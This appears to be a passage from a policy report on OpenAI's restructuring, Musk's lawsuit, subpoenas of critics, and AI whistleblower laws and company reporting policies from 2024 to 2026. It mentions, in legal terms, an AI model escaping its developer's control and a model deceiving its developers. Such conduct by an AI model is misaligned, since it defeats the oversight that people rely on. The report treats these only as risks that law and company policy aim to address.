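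In June two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*. The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes a collection drawn from more than 200 sources that covers the exit contracts, missed safety commitments and directors' business interests. Much of the material was already public, but it was useful to have in one place while two attorneys general were deciding what to demand. The collection came out too late to have caused the May reversal.

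The attorneys general agreed in late October not to oppose a revised plan. The main terms had changed as follows:

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan | October 2025 settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Not promised | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Full management | Minority shareholder's rights | Appoints and removes directors | Appoints and removes directors, approves safety decisions |
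| Independent majority on the board | Yes | Not promised | Not promised | Yes |
| Cap on investors' profits | Yes | Reportedly none | None | None |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | Not promised | No, apart from its safety powers |
| Promise to help a safer rival that is close to AGI | Yes | Not promised | Not promised | Yes, but not in the certificate |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus profits above the cap | Reportedly $30 billion | "Large", with no figure | 26%, about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

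The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, may attend all PBC board meetings but cannot sit on that board. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) also requires annual public reports, regular meetings with Bonta's office and 21 days' notice before OpenAI changes the PBC's mission or sells control of it. Bonta cannot veto such a change and would have to go to court to stop it.

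### What the critics won

Critics can fairly claim some credit for these terms, but they did not start the process. Jennings began her review six months before the first Not For Private Gain letter, and her office says that she and Bonta prompted the May reversal. The critics' strongest claim is to the rule that directors must ignore shareholders' interests on safety and security. They had asked for the certificate to give the mission priority, and the attorneys general obtained this for safety and security decisions. Lawyers for the attorneys general might have thought of it themselves, but the critics had publicly explained why the May plan would not work without it.

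The campaigners lost on money and on AGI. OpenAI removed the profit cap, and the public can't tell how much that cost the nonprofit because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the details of the old cap or the size of the nonprofit's new right to shares. That right takes effect only if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warns that this could tempt the nonprofit to favour speed over caution. The campaigners still called the result a substantial improvement on the December plan.

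The new controls also depend on who holds them. Apart from Kolter, the same directors initially sat on both boards, so they had to supervise themselves. The settlement required only one more director to leave the PBC board within a year. Other shareholders can also remove up to a third of the PBC board in any year by a two-thirds vote. Because the nonprofit holds 26 percent, removing directors against its wishes would take about nine tenths of the remaining shares.

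In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), experts and advocates said the for-profit company could still end up in charge. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The directors arguably tried to when they dismissed Altman in 2023, but they failed, which supports his conclusion. However, the settlement undercuts OpenAI's claim that it had to remove nonprofit control to attract capital, because by May 2026 investors valued the company at $852 billion with part of that control still in place.

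### Musk's lawsuit fails

Musk wanted a court to undo the restructuring. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and said that Altman and Greg Brockman had turned a charity into a business without his knowledge. He asked the court to remove both men and dismantle the for-profit company. OpenAI and Microsoft might also have had to pay OpenAI's nonprofit up to $150 billion, according to Ruwitch (2026). OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain only a nonprofit, and that Musk had sued because he could not control it and now owned a competitor, xAI.

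On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The jurors ruled only on timing and did not decide whether anyone had betrayed the charity, The Decoder noted. Musk said he would appeal. The judge suggested this would be difficult, because the timing was a question of fact and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer (Fortune, 2026).

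The suit informed the public more than it helped the nonprofit. It produced the sworn testimony about Altman's dismissal and Brockman's disclosure that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. The attorneys general had already won binding terms without a trial.

### The subpoenas

The lawsuit also gave OpenAI a way to investigate its critics. OpenAI's lawyers had told Bonta that powerful detractors, many of whom would profit if the company failed, had "sponsored a false narrative" about it. They named only Musk in that passage. In 2025 the company sent subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to at least seven nonprofits. Six had no part in the case, and the seventh had only filed a supporting brief, according to Particle News.

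The seventh was Encode, which had three staff. In August a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Encode received another subpoena. OpenAI wanted any documents about any role Musk had in founding Encode, and any messages exchanged with him or Mark Zuckerberg, whom Musk had reportedly tried to bring into a bid for OpenAI that February. Calvin said no such documents existed, according to *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi.

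OpenAI also asked Encode for everything it had about SB 53, the California safety bill that Encode was supporting, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. It demanded all of the Midas Project's communications with journalists, legislators, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said he would happily have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him if it had simply asked. He later said that insurers had refused to cover the organisation because of news reports about the subpoena.

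Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas routine fact-finding. He said the company wanted to know who was funding groups that had begun criticising its restructuring around the time Musk did. He added that sheriffs often deliver such papers. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only suggested ways to harmonise it with other standards. Some of his colleagues were unconvinced, including Joshua Achiam, then head of mission alignment, who wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so.

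OpenAI was entitled to ask whether a competitor was secretly paying its critics. Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and the institute had campaigned alongside Encode in 2023, so the suspicion had some basis. But OpenAI could have answered the question by requesting only funding records and contacts with Musk. Its demand for messages with former employees went much further, because it could have exposed people who had spoken to a watchdog in confidence. Even an unsuccessful demand of that kind may discourage other insiders from contacting watchdogs.

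### Who pays for the argument

*The OpenAI Files* said it had received no money or help from Musk, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft or any other competitor, according to Filonov. Encode told the court only that nobody else had paid for its brief, and its statement didn't cover who funded the group's other work. Many AI safety nonprofits rely on Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. Readers should know about these connections, but they can check a leaked contract or a legal argument without trusting whoever funded the work.

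The industry's political spending is much larger than these watchdogs' budgets. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). It wants one national set of AI rules and argues that differing state laws would slow American companies and help China. In January 2026 it announced that it had raised $125 million in 2025 and had $70 million left.

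Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running for Congress. Its advertisements had little to do with AI safety and attacked his earlier job at Palantir and that company's work for immigration enforcement. The *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta was separately preparing to spend $65 million on state elections.

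Safety advocates responded with a network of their own, Public First, led by the former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. It aimed to raise $50 million to $75 million for candidates who supported AI safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the network's advocacy arm.

Anthropic has a commercial interest here too. It already publishes the kind of safety reports that the new state laws require, so complying may cost it less than it would cost a competitor that doesn't publish them. Its donation was less than a sixth of what Leading the Future said it had raised in 2025, but large enough that a candidate backed by safety groups could also owe a good deal to a frontier developer.

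## Legal protection for AI whistleblowers, 2024 to 2026

Insiders who want to report an AI developer need protection from dismissal, unlike the watchdog groups that challenged OpenAI's restructuring, which had no jobs there to lose. Most American frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where the main protection is section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. It forbids retaliation against employees who have reasonable cause to believe that conduct is illegal and report it to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with the power to fix the problem.

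Section 1102.5 protects employees even when finding problems is part of their job, and in 2023 the California Supreme Court ruled that it applies even when the person they tell already knows about the problem. If the employer punishes an employee within 90 days of the report, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer offers another explanation. But the employee must believe that somebody broke a statute, rule or regulation. Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank, the federal laws that Trevor Murray and the OpenAI complainants relied on, mostly cover fraud and breaches of securities law.

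Legal protection for employees who report violations of the law covers some AI dangers better than others. Robert Gruendel, who led product safety at the robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in November 2025. He said it had fired him days after he complained that its humanoid robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure said it had dismissed him for poor performance. California employers already have a legal duty to keep their workplaces safe, so an engineer can cite a law when she warns that a robot might injure her colleagues, but she may have none to cite when she warns that a language model might help a stranger make a pathogen.

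### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California State Senator Scott Wiener first tried to close this gap in 2024 with SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Developers of the most expensive models would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. Their staff could have told the state attorney general or labor commissioner about an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill counted contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers as employees if they worked on these risks.

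OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders publicly criticised OpenAI's position, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law aimed at the most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models could be just as dangerous. This objection did not apply to the whistleblower provisions, which also covered reports about smaller models.

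Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, suggested that whistleblower protection might extend to conduct that breaks no law, such as a company's failure to follow its own safety policy. Wiener had already introduced SB 53 as a short bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. He now added rules on transparency. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, Encode was one of its sponsors and Anthropic supported it. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which represent technology companies, opposed it. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto.

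The final bill protected far fewer people than SB 1047 would have. Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened the safeguards.

### What SB 53 protects

The ban on retaliation applies to every frontier developer. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some further duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

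The special protections apply only to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Someone who tests models for help with biological weapons clearly qualifies. An engineer who prepares models for release probably doesn't, although she may be the first to notice a missing test result. Contractors, advisers and outside evaluators do not qualify.

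A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, but only one that results from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

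- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escapes the control of its developer or user

Under the single-incident rule, if a chatbot contributed to hundreds of separate suicides, the deaths would not count towards the 50. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Whatever the reason for her dismissal, child safety is unlikely to meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic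 risk.

SB 53 also protects reports that a developer has broken the law's own transparency rules, and this protection may prove more useful. A large frontier developer must publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. If a company commits to a test in its framework and skips it, it has probably broken the law. Any employee could report this under section 1102.5, because SB 53 expressly preserves that right for staff who are not covered employees.

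This partly answers the criticism that SB 53 protects too few people. But the company writes its own framework, so it largely decides what its staff can report. An engineer can show that the company broke a specific promise much more easily than she can show that it broke a promise to test "as appropriate". The company can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

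A covered employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or California's Office of Emergency Services, although developers must send their own reports of critical safety incidents to that office.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Each month, they must update whoever made a report on the investigation and the actions taken in response. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors, except those accused in the report.

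SB 53 uses the same contributing-factor standard for retaliation claims as Sarbanes-Oxley. A court can award the employee her lawyers' fees and order temporary relief, taking into account whether her treatment might discourage her colleagues from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the relief, so she might keep her salary during a case that could last for years. SB 53 offers no reward for reporting, and its penalties of up to $1 million apply to breaches of the transparency rules, not to retaliation.

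Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with creating a secure channel and requiring companies to tell employees about their rights. These duties may help even if nobody sues, because employees who don't know they are protected have little reason to speak.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It applies to any business that pays people for work, whatever its size and however much computing power it uses. It protects current and former employees and independent contractors.

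The federal bill would protect reports of a violation of federal law connected with AI, or of a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths. A separate provision covers security lapses that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about foreign spies would probably have qualified for protection, even if OpenAI's poor security broke no law.

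Under the bill, whistleblowers could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with the power to act. It would not protect disclosures to the press or require companies to set up an anonymous reporting channel.

A whistleblower who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department made no final decision within 180 days, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. She would have to meet the same contributing-factor standard as in California. If she won, she could get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs. Her employer could not force her into arbitration or make her sign these rights away.

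The bill allows up to six years to bring a court case, but a whistleblower must first complain to the Department of Labor, under procedures borrowed from an aviation whistleblower law. That law sets a 90-day limit for complaints, and the bill does not clearly replace it. An engineer who spent four months looking for a lawyer before complaining might therefore lose her claim.

### Proposed amendments

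AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, another nonprofit, support the bill but want to change it. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) first recommend removing the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that this wording would require a whistleblower to show both that there was a danger and that her employer responded inadequately, and that the employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic.

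This somewhat overstates the burden, because the bill requires only a reasonable belief that the employer had failed to respond. A simpler reason to remove the words is that an engineer who first warns her manager of a danger may have no failure to report, since the company has not yet had a chance to respond. The bill could therefore leave her least protected when she raises the problem internally first, as most companies would want.

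Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws. Under the current text, an engineer who reported her company for breaking SB 53 would have no federal claim on that ground, even though SB 53 regulates her work more directly than any federal statute does.

Another amendment would cover outside evaluators. Developers often let nonprofits test their models under unpaid partnerships. A nonprofit's researchers might discover that a developer had published only the flattering results, but the bill would not protect them against the developer because they do not work for it. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement. Independent academics who test released products on their own initiative would still be unprotected.

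The bill also doesn't say whether the lost pay it doubles includes equity, and courts have disagreed about how to treat unvested shares and options. If a court doubled only the salary, a typical Anthropic engineer might get as little as $479,000 for a lost year, based on the pay figures AIWI uses, which is less than the $557,000 she would have earned by staying silent. Gitau and colleagues propose that the bill explicitly cover equity.

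They would also follow the SEC's Rule 21F-17 in banning contracts that discourage reporting. The bill makes such contracts unenforceable against a whistleblower, but this helps only people who know about it. Sayidali and colleagues note that a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that broad non-disclosure agreements deter people from reporting even when courts would not enforce them.

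The most contentious proposal would protect people who go public when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. Gitau and colleagues call protection for direct public disclosure unprecedented in the United States. The main federal laws for private employees don't provide it, but government employees already have it. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that the government planned to cut marshals from overnight flights during a hijacking alert. The government later fired him, but in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 in his favor, rejecting the government's argument that the law specifically prohibited his disclosure. Congress would be extending an existing principle to companies, though disclosures could expose companies' trade secrets and the public has a weaker claim to information about them.

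### Objections to the bill

Employers have reason to worry about the bill's breadth. Its definition of AI covers systems that learn from data or act with little human oversight, so the bill could apply to a bank's fraud detector or a hospital's scheduling software. A worker could take confidential information to any of the 535 voting members of Congress without warning the company first, and few members' offices can protect model weights from spies. A narrower bill could apply only to advanced models and name a secure office to receive technical secrets.

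The bill's supporters answer that vague unease would not qualify, because the bill requires a reasonable belief and a substantial and specific danger. In June 2025, more than 20 public interest groups urged Congress to pass it, according to *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*, an analysis by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers. The groups cited retaliation and the chilling effect of non-disclosure agreements.

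Like most whistleblower laws, the bill does not make anyone responsible for acting on the warnings. An engineer fired for reporting a dangerous model might be reinstated while the model stayed on sale.

### Federal bills that could help or override

Grassley's bill went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the idea its best chance of a vote. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any version it has not passed by then will lapse.

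In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which runs to 269 pages (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026, *US Federal*). Large frontier developers would have to publish and follow safety frameworks and hire licensed outside auditors. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes protection, with double back pay, for employees and contractors who report "a violation of federal AI law", but mentions none for those who report dangers that break no law.

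The draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. These probably include SB 53's transparency rules and might include its whistleblower chapter, though California could argue that the chapter regulates employment and not AI development. Section 1102.5 would stay in force because it applies to every industry. A safety tester in San Francisco might therefore gain a federal right to double back pay but lose her state right to report a catastrophic danger that broke no law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

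In September three senators, including the Republican majority leader, John Thune, were negotiating a stronger bill. It would require developers to design products to prevent catastrophic risks, would let the government block certain unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The senators had not published any text, so outsiders could not tell whether the bill protected whistleblowers. One of the three, Amy Klobuchar, co-sponsored Grassley's bill. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

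### The European Union

European law covers more people and, in some cases, lets them go public. The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects employees, contractors, volunteers, job applicants, shareholders, board members and people who work for suppliers. A whistleblower can go to the press if the authorities have failed to act on her report, or if she has reasonable grounds to believe the public is in imminent danger. Once she shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for other reasons. The organisation that receives a report must normally acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months, deadlines that Ganz and Koch point to as a model for other laws.

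The EU's Whistleblower Directive applies only to breaches of certain EU laws. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extended it to breaches of that act from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of the act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027 or later. The proposal did not delay Article 87 or the main duties of companies that develop general-purpose models.

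The duties that the EU's AI Act places on developers matter as much as the whistleblower rules. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against misuse, and assess and reduce serious risks. A company that skips a dangerous-capability test may therefore be breaking European law even if it breaks no US law. The EU's whistleblower directive also covers conduct that is technically lawful but defeats the purpose of a rule, which could help an employee whose company ran a test too weak to find anything.

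The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can report anonymously in any official EU language and exchange messages with the office through a secure inbox. For the tool's first eight months, the directive did not protect people whose reports concerned only breaches of the AI Act. An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool, but if she were fired for reporting, she probably could not rely on a European court to get her job back.

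### Britain, New York and Illinois

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 has no special rules for AI, but it already covers dangers that break no law. It protects workers, including staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters, if they reasonably believe that their report is in the public interest and tends to show a danger to anyone's health or safety. They can report to their employer or to a regulator on an official list, and to the press under stricter conditions.

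The British act has two drawbacks for AI staff. The official list contains no regulator with general responsibility for frontier models. And a dismissed employee must usually show that her report was the main reason for the dismissal, which is much harder than showing that it contributed.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no whistleblower section; legislators removed one from an early draft. New York employees can instead rely on section 740 of the state's labour law, which covers any "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", whether or not it is illegal. The section also protects former employees and individual contractors. An employee normally has to make a good-faith effort to warn her employer before going to a public body.

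Since January 2025, Illinois's general Whistleblower Act has covered substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, although Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the only exception among states that otherwise protect reports of illegality. Employees in Illinois therefore do not have to depend on SB 315, the state's new frontier AI law. SB 315 and the RAISE Act will still help whistleblowers indirectly, because both create duties that a company can break.

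### One skipped test under eight sets of rules

Suppose a developer releases a model without its usual test of whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. No American law requires the test, and the developer's published framework doesn't promise it. An engineer thinks skipping the test is dangerous and tells her manager and an appropriate government agency. The table shows, for each place, whether the law would protect her from retaliation if she worked there, and how the answer changes for other people.

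| Law | Employee | Contractor | Staff of an outside evaluator | Employee on a work visa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California section 1102.5 | No | No | No | No |
| California SB 53 | Only if she works on safety risks and the danger is catastrophic | No | No | Same as other employees, and a court order could save her job during the case |
| Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank | Only if the company misled investors | Uncertain, on the same condition | Unlikely | Same as other employees |
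| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Probably | Probably | No, unless the developer pays her | Probably, but she might have to leave the country |
| EU directive and AI Act | Yes, if she reasonably believes the AI Act required the test | Yes, on the same condition | Probably, on the same condition | Same as other employees |
| UK act | Probably | Only if she legally counts as a worker | Unlikely | Same as other employees |
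| New York section 740 | Probably | Probably, if she works as an individual | Unlikely | Probably, and reporting her to immigration authorities counts as retaliation |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Probably | Usually not | Unlikely | Same as other employees |

The "probably" entries are difficult because several of these laws require a specific danger, and when a test is skipped, nobody knows how dangerous the model is. In 2010 a federal appeals court considered the same phrase in the case of Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, who had told a newspaper that staff shortages were making parks less safe. The court said judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. An engineer would have a stronger case if the previous model had nearly failed the same test than if all earlier models had been harmless.

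If the company had promised in its framework to run the test, California Labor Code section 1102.5 would protect her and any other employee who reported that the company had broken SB 53. It still would not protect a contractor or an evaluator.

A visa holder has nearly the same legal rights as other workers but much less time to use them. A worker on an H-1B visa, the usual one for foreign engineers, generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country. Under the federal bill, she might have to wait 180 days before she could go to court. Gitau and colleagues propose letting her stay and work while her complaint is pending.

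An outside evaluator usually doesn't work for the developer, so the developer can't fire her, but it can withdraw her organisation's access to future models. No American law in the table clearly treats that as retaliation. Her own employer may also prefer her to keep quiet, since its work depends on that access.

### The first test of SB 53

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came from a watchdog group, the Midas Project, rather than a whistleblower. In February 2026 it said that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards against such a model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers. OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant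 to require these safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods, which it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could do. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

The dispute depended on published documents, so the Midas Project did not need a source inside OpenAI. An insider could have explained how the company's staff had understood the wording before the release. SB 53 gives insiders a protected channel to the state, but it is not yet public whether any have used it, because the law exempts their reports from public records requests. The attorney general must publish anonymised summaries of the reports every year, beginning in 2027.

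## Company reporting channels and independent support, 2024 to 2026

Most insiders report a problem to their own company before they go to a government official. Three quarters of the people the SEC rewarded for tips in 2021 had first raised the problem at work, according to AIWI's campaign page *AI Companies*. How a company handles such a report depends on its internal rules, which most frontier developers keep private.

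### What happens to a report at OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detailed rules. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) was three pages long and came out five months after the dispute over OpenAI's exit contracts. The version dated 12 January 2026 is 13 pages long and applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It mentions former employees only in an appendix for the European Union.

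Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff can report misconduct to a manager or to the compliance, legal, security or human resources teams. They can also use the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline that the compliance team manages. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who gathers documents, interviews people and works out whether anyone broke a law or company policy. The investigator then discusses the findings with human resources and agrees the outcome with "the appropriate manager". OpenAI may tell the board's audit committee about serious allegations.

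OpenAI normally updates the person who made the report within 30 days and tells them when it has resolved the matter, though privacy may limit the details. If the complaint was about retaliation or harassment, the company may check on them again 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

OpenAI handles concerns about AI safety through a different process. Its compliance team asks experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team may conclude that they are and end the review. Otherwise, it can pass the concern to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. It promises to tell the person who raised the concern when the review is over but sets no deadline.

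Treating safety concerns separately from misconduct makes some sense, because many safety disputes are about judgement and an investigator may find nobody at fault. But the boundary is unclear when, for example, an engineer reports that OpenAI skipped a test that its safety framework requires. The policy counts an intentional breach of a safety rule as misconduct, but it also gives "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as an example of a safety concern. How the compliance team classifies the report could decide whether anyone formally investigates it.

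It is also unclear whether executives could see reports that accuse them. OpenAI shares reports only with people who need to know, but AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found no separate process for complaints about senior leaders and no right of appeal. AIWI also doubts that employees could enforce the company's promises in court, because American employment contracts usually let employers dismiss people at will.

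The policy forbids retaliation but does not count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation. That exception is reasonable, but employers accused of retaliation often cite poor performance, as Figure AI did when it dismissed Robert Gruendel. Staff may go to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first, and the policy mentions the California attorney general's hotline. Outside the EU appendix, the policy does not protect staff who go to the press, and it treats leaks to the media as misconduct. An engineer who raises a safety concern through OpenAI's own hotline can therefore be reported through the same hotline for leaking it.

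### How the other companies compare

Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025, but only for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its framework for managing catastrophic risks. A separate, unpublished policy covers lawbreaking and other misconduct. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that reports went to the responsible scaling officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company. Because he was responsible for making sure Anthropic followed the RSP, a report of a breach might also be a criticism of his work. Reports about his behaviour went to Anthropic's president. In February 2026 Anthropic added more reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

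The other main source is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which draws on public documents and companies' answers to a survey. The table is current to June 2026, except for xAI, which last answered the survey in 2025.

| Company | What it has published | Who receives a safety report | Former staff and contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy, January 2026 | Compliance team, sometimes a board committee | Contractors, but former staff only in the EU |
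| Anthropic | RSP policy, revised February 2026 | Responsible scaling officer in the December 2025 version | Both |
| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct | Not public | Contractors, and former staff according to its index score |
| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | Chief AI officer and two others, under a planned procedure | Both |
| xAI | No policy | Not public | Employees only, as of July 2025 |

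All five companies say they forbid retaliation. OpenAI and Anthropic accept anonymous reports, and Meta has promised to accept them under its new procedure for AI risks. That procedure would send every report to the chief AI officer, who might be responsible for the model being reported.

Meta's treatment of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy, makes its written promises less credible. In 2025 she published a critical memoir, *Careless People*. Meta said she had broken a non-disparagement agreement and obtained an emergency arbitration order that stopped her from promoting the book. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Meta has called the book out of date and partly false, but a company can answer false claims without binding former employees to a non-disparagement agreement.

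A Google DeepMind engineer told a British employment tribunal that Google had unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military work for Israel. Google disputes his account. In a July 2025 survey response to the Future of Life Institute (2025), xAI said it kept its whistleblowing policy private because the policy applied only to its own employees. That is a poor reason, because anyone considering a job at xAI would also want to read the policy.

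Neither AIWI's campaign nor the index rated Microsoft. Microsoft has a public code of conduct and takes anonymous reports, and the Future of Life Institute names it, with Volkswagen and Siemens, among large companies that are open about their reporting systems. But many companies, including Microsoft, now sell products built on another developer's model. An internal hotline can do little about a fault that only the supplier can fix, as Shane Jones found when Microsoft referred him to OpenAI.

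### AIWI's campaign for publication

In July 2025 AIWI began asking OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral to publish their whistleblowing policies. Only OpenAI had done so. More than 35 organisations and individuals supported the campaign. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

AIWI set two levels of transparency. A company reaches the first by publishing its full policy, including who can report, who investigates and how long that takes. For the second, it must also publish evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, what it did about them and how many people left after making one. AIWI graded only openness, so a company could reach the first level with a bad policy, or the second with figures showing that it had punished whistleblowers.

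Of the other five companies, only Anthropic has since published a policy, which AIWI called partial. AIWI also praised Anthropic for acting without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. That praise was generous, because SB 53's requirement for an anonymous channel took effect two weeks later, though the law does not make companies publish their policies. By June 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had still not published theirs in full.

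OpenAI's revised policy at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. OpenAI may have made these changes anyway, since it told AIWI that it was already rewriting the policy when the recommendations arrived.

None of the six has reached the second level. Companies elsewhere reach it more often. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54 percent published figures on their whistleblowing cases. These figures need careful reading because a company with no reports may have no problems, or its staff may be too frightened to report them.

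### What the safety index measures

The Future of Life Institute also tries to judge the quality of the policies. It scores each company from 0 to 10 on 29 points, which come mostly from international standards and the EU directive. It groups the points under five headings, and each heading counts equally towards the average. These were the scores in July 2026:

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
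|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and who can use them | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
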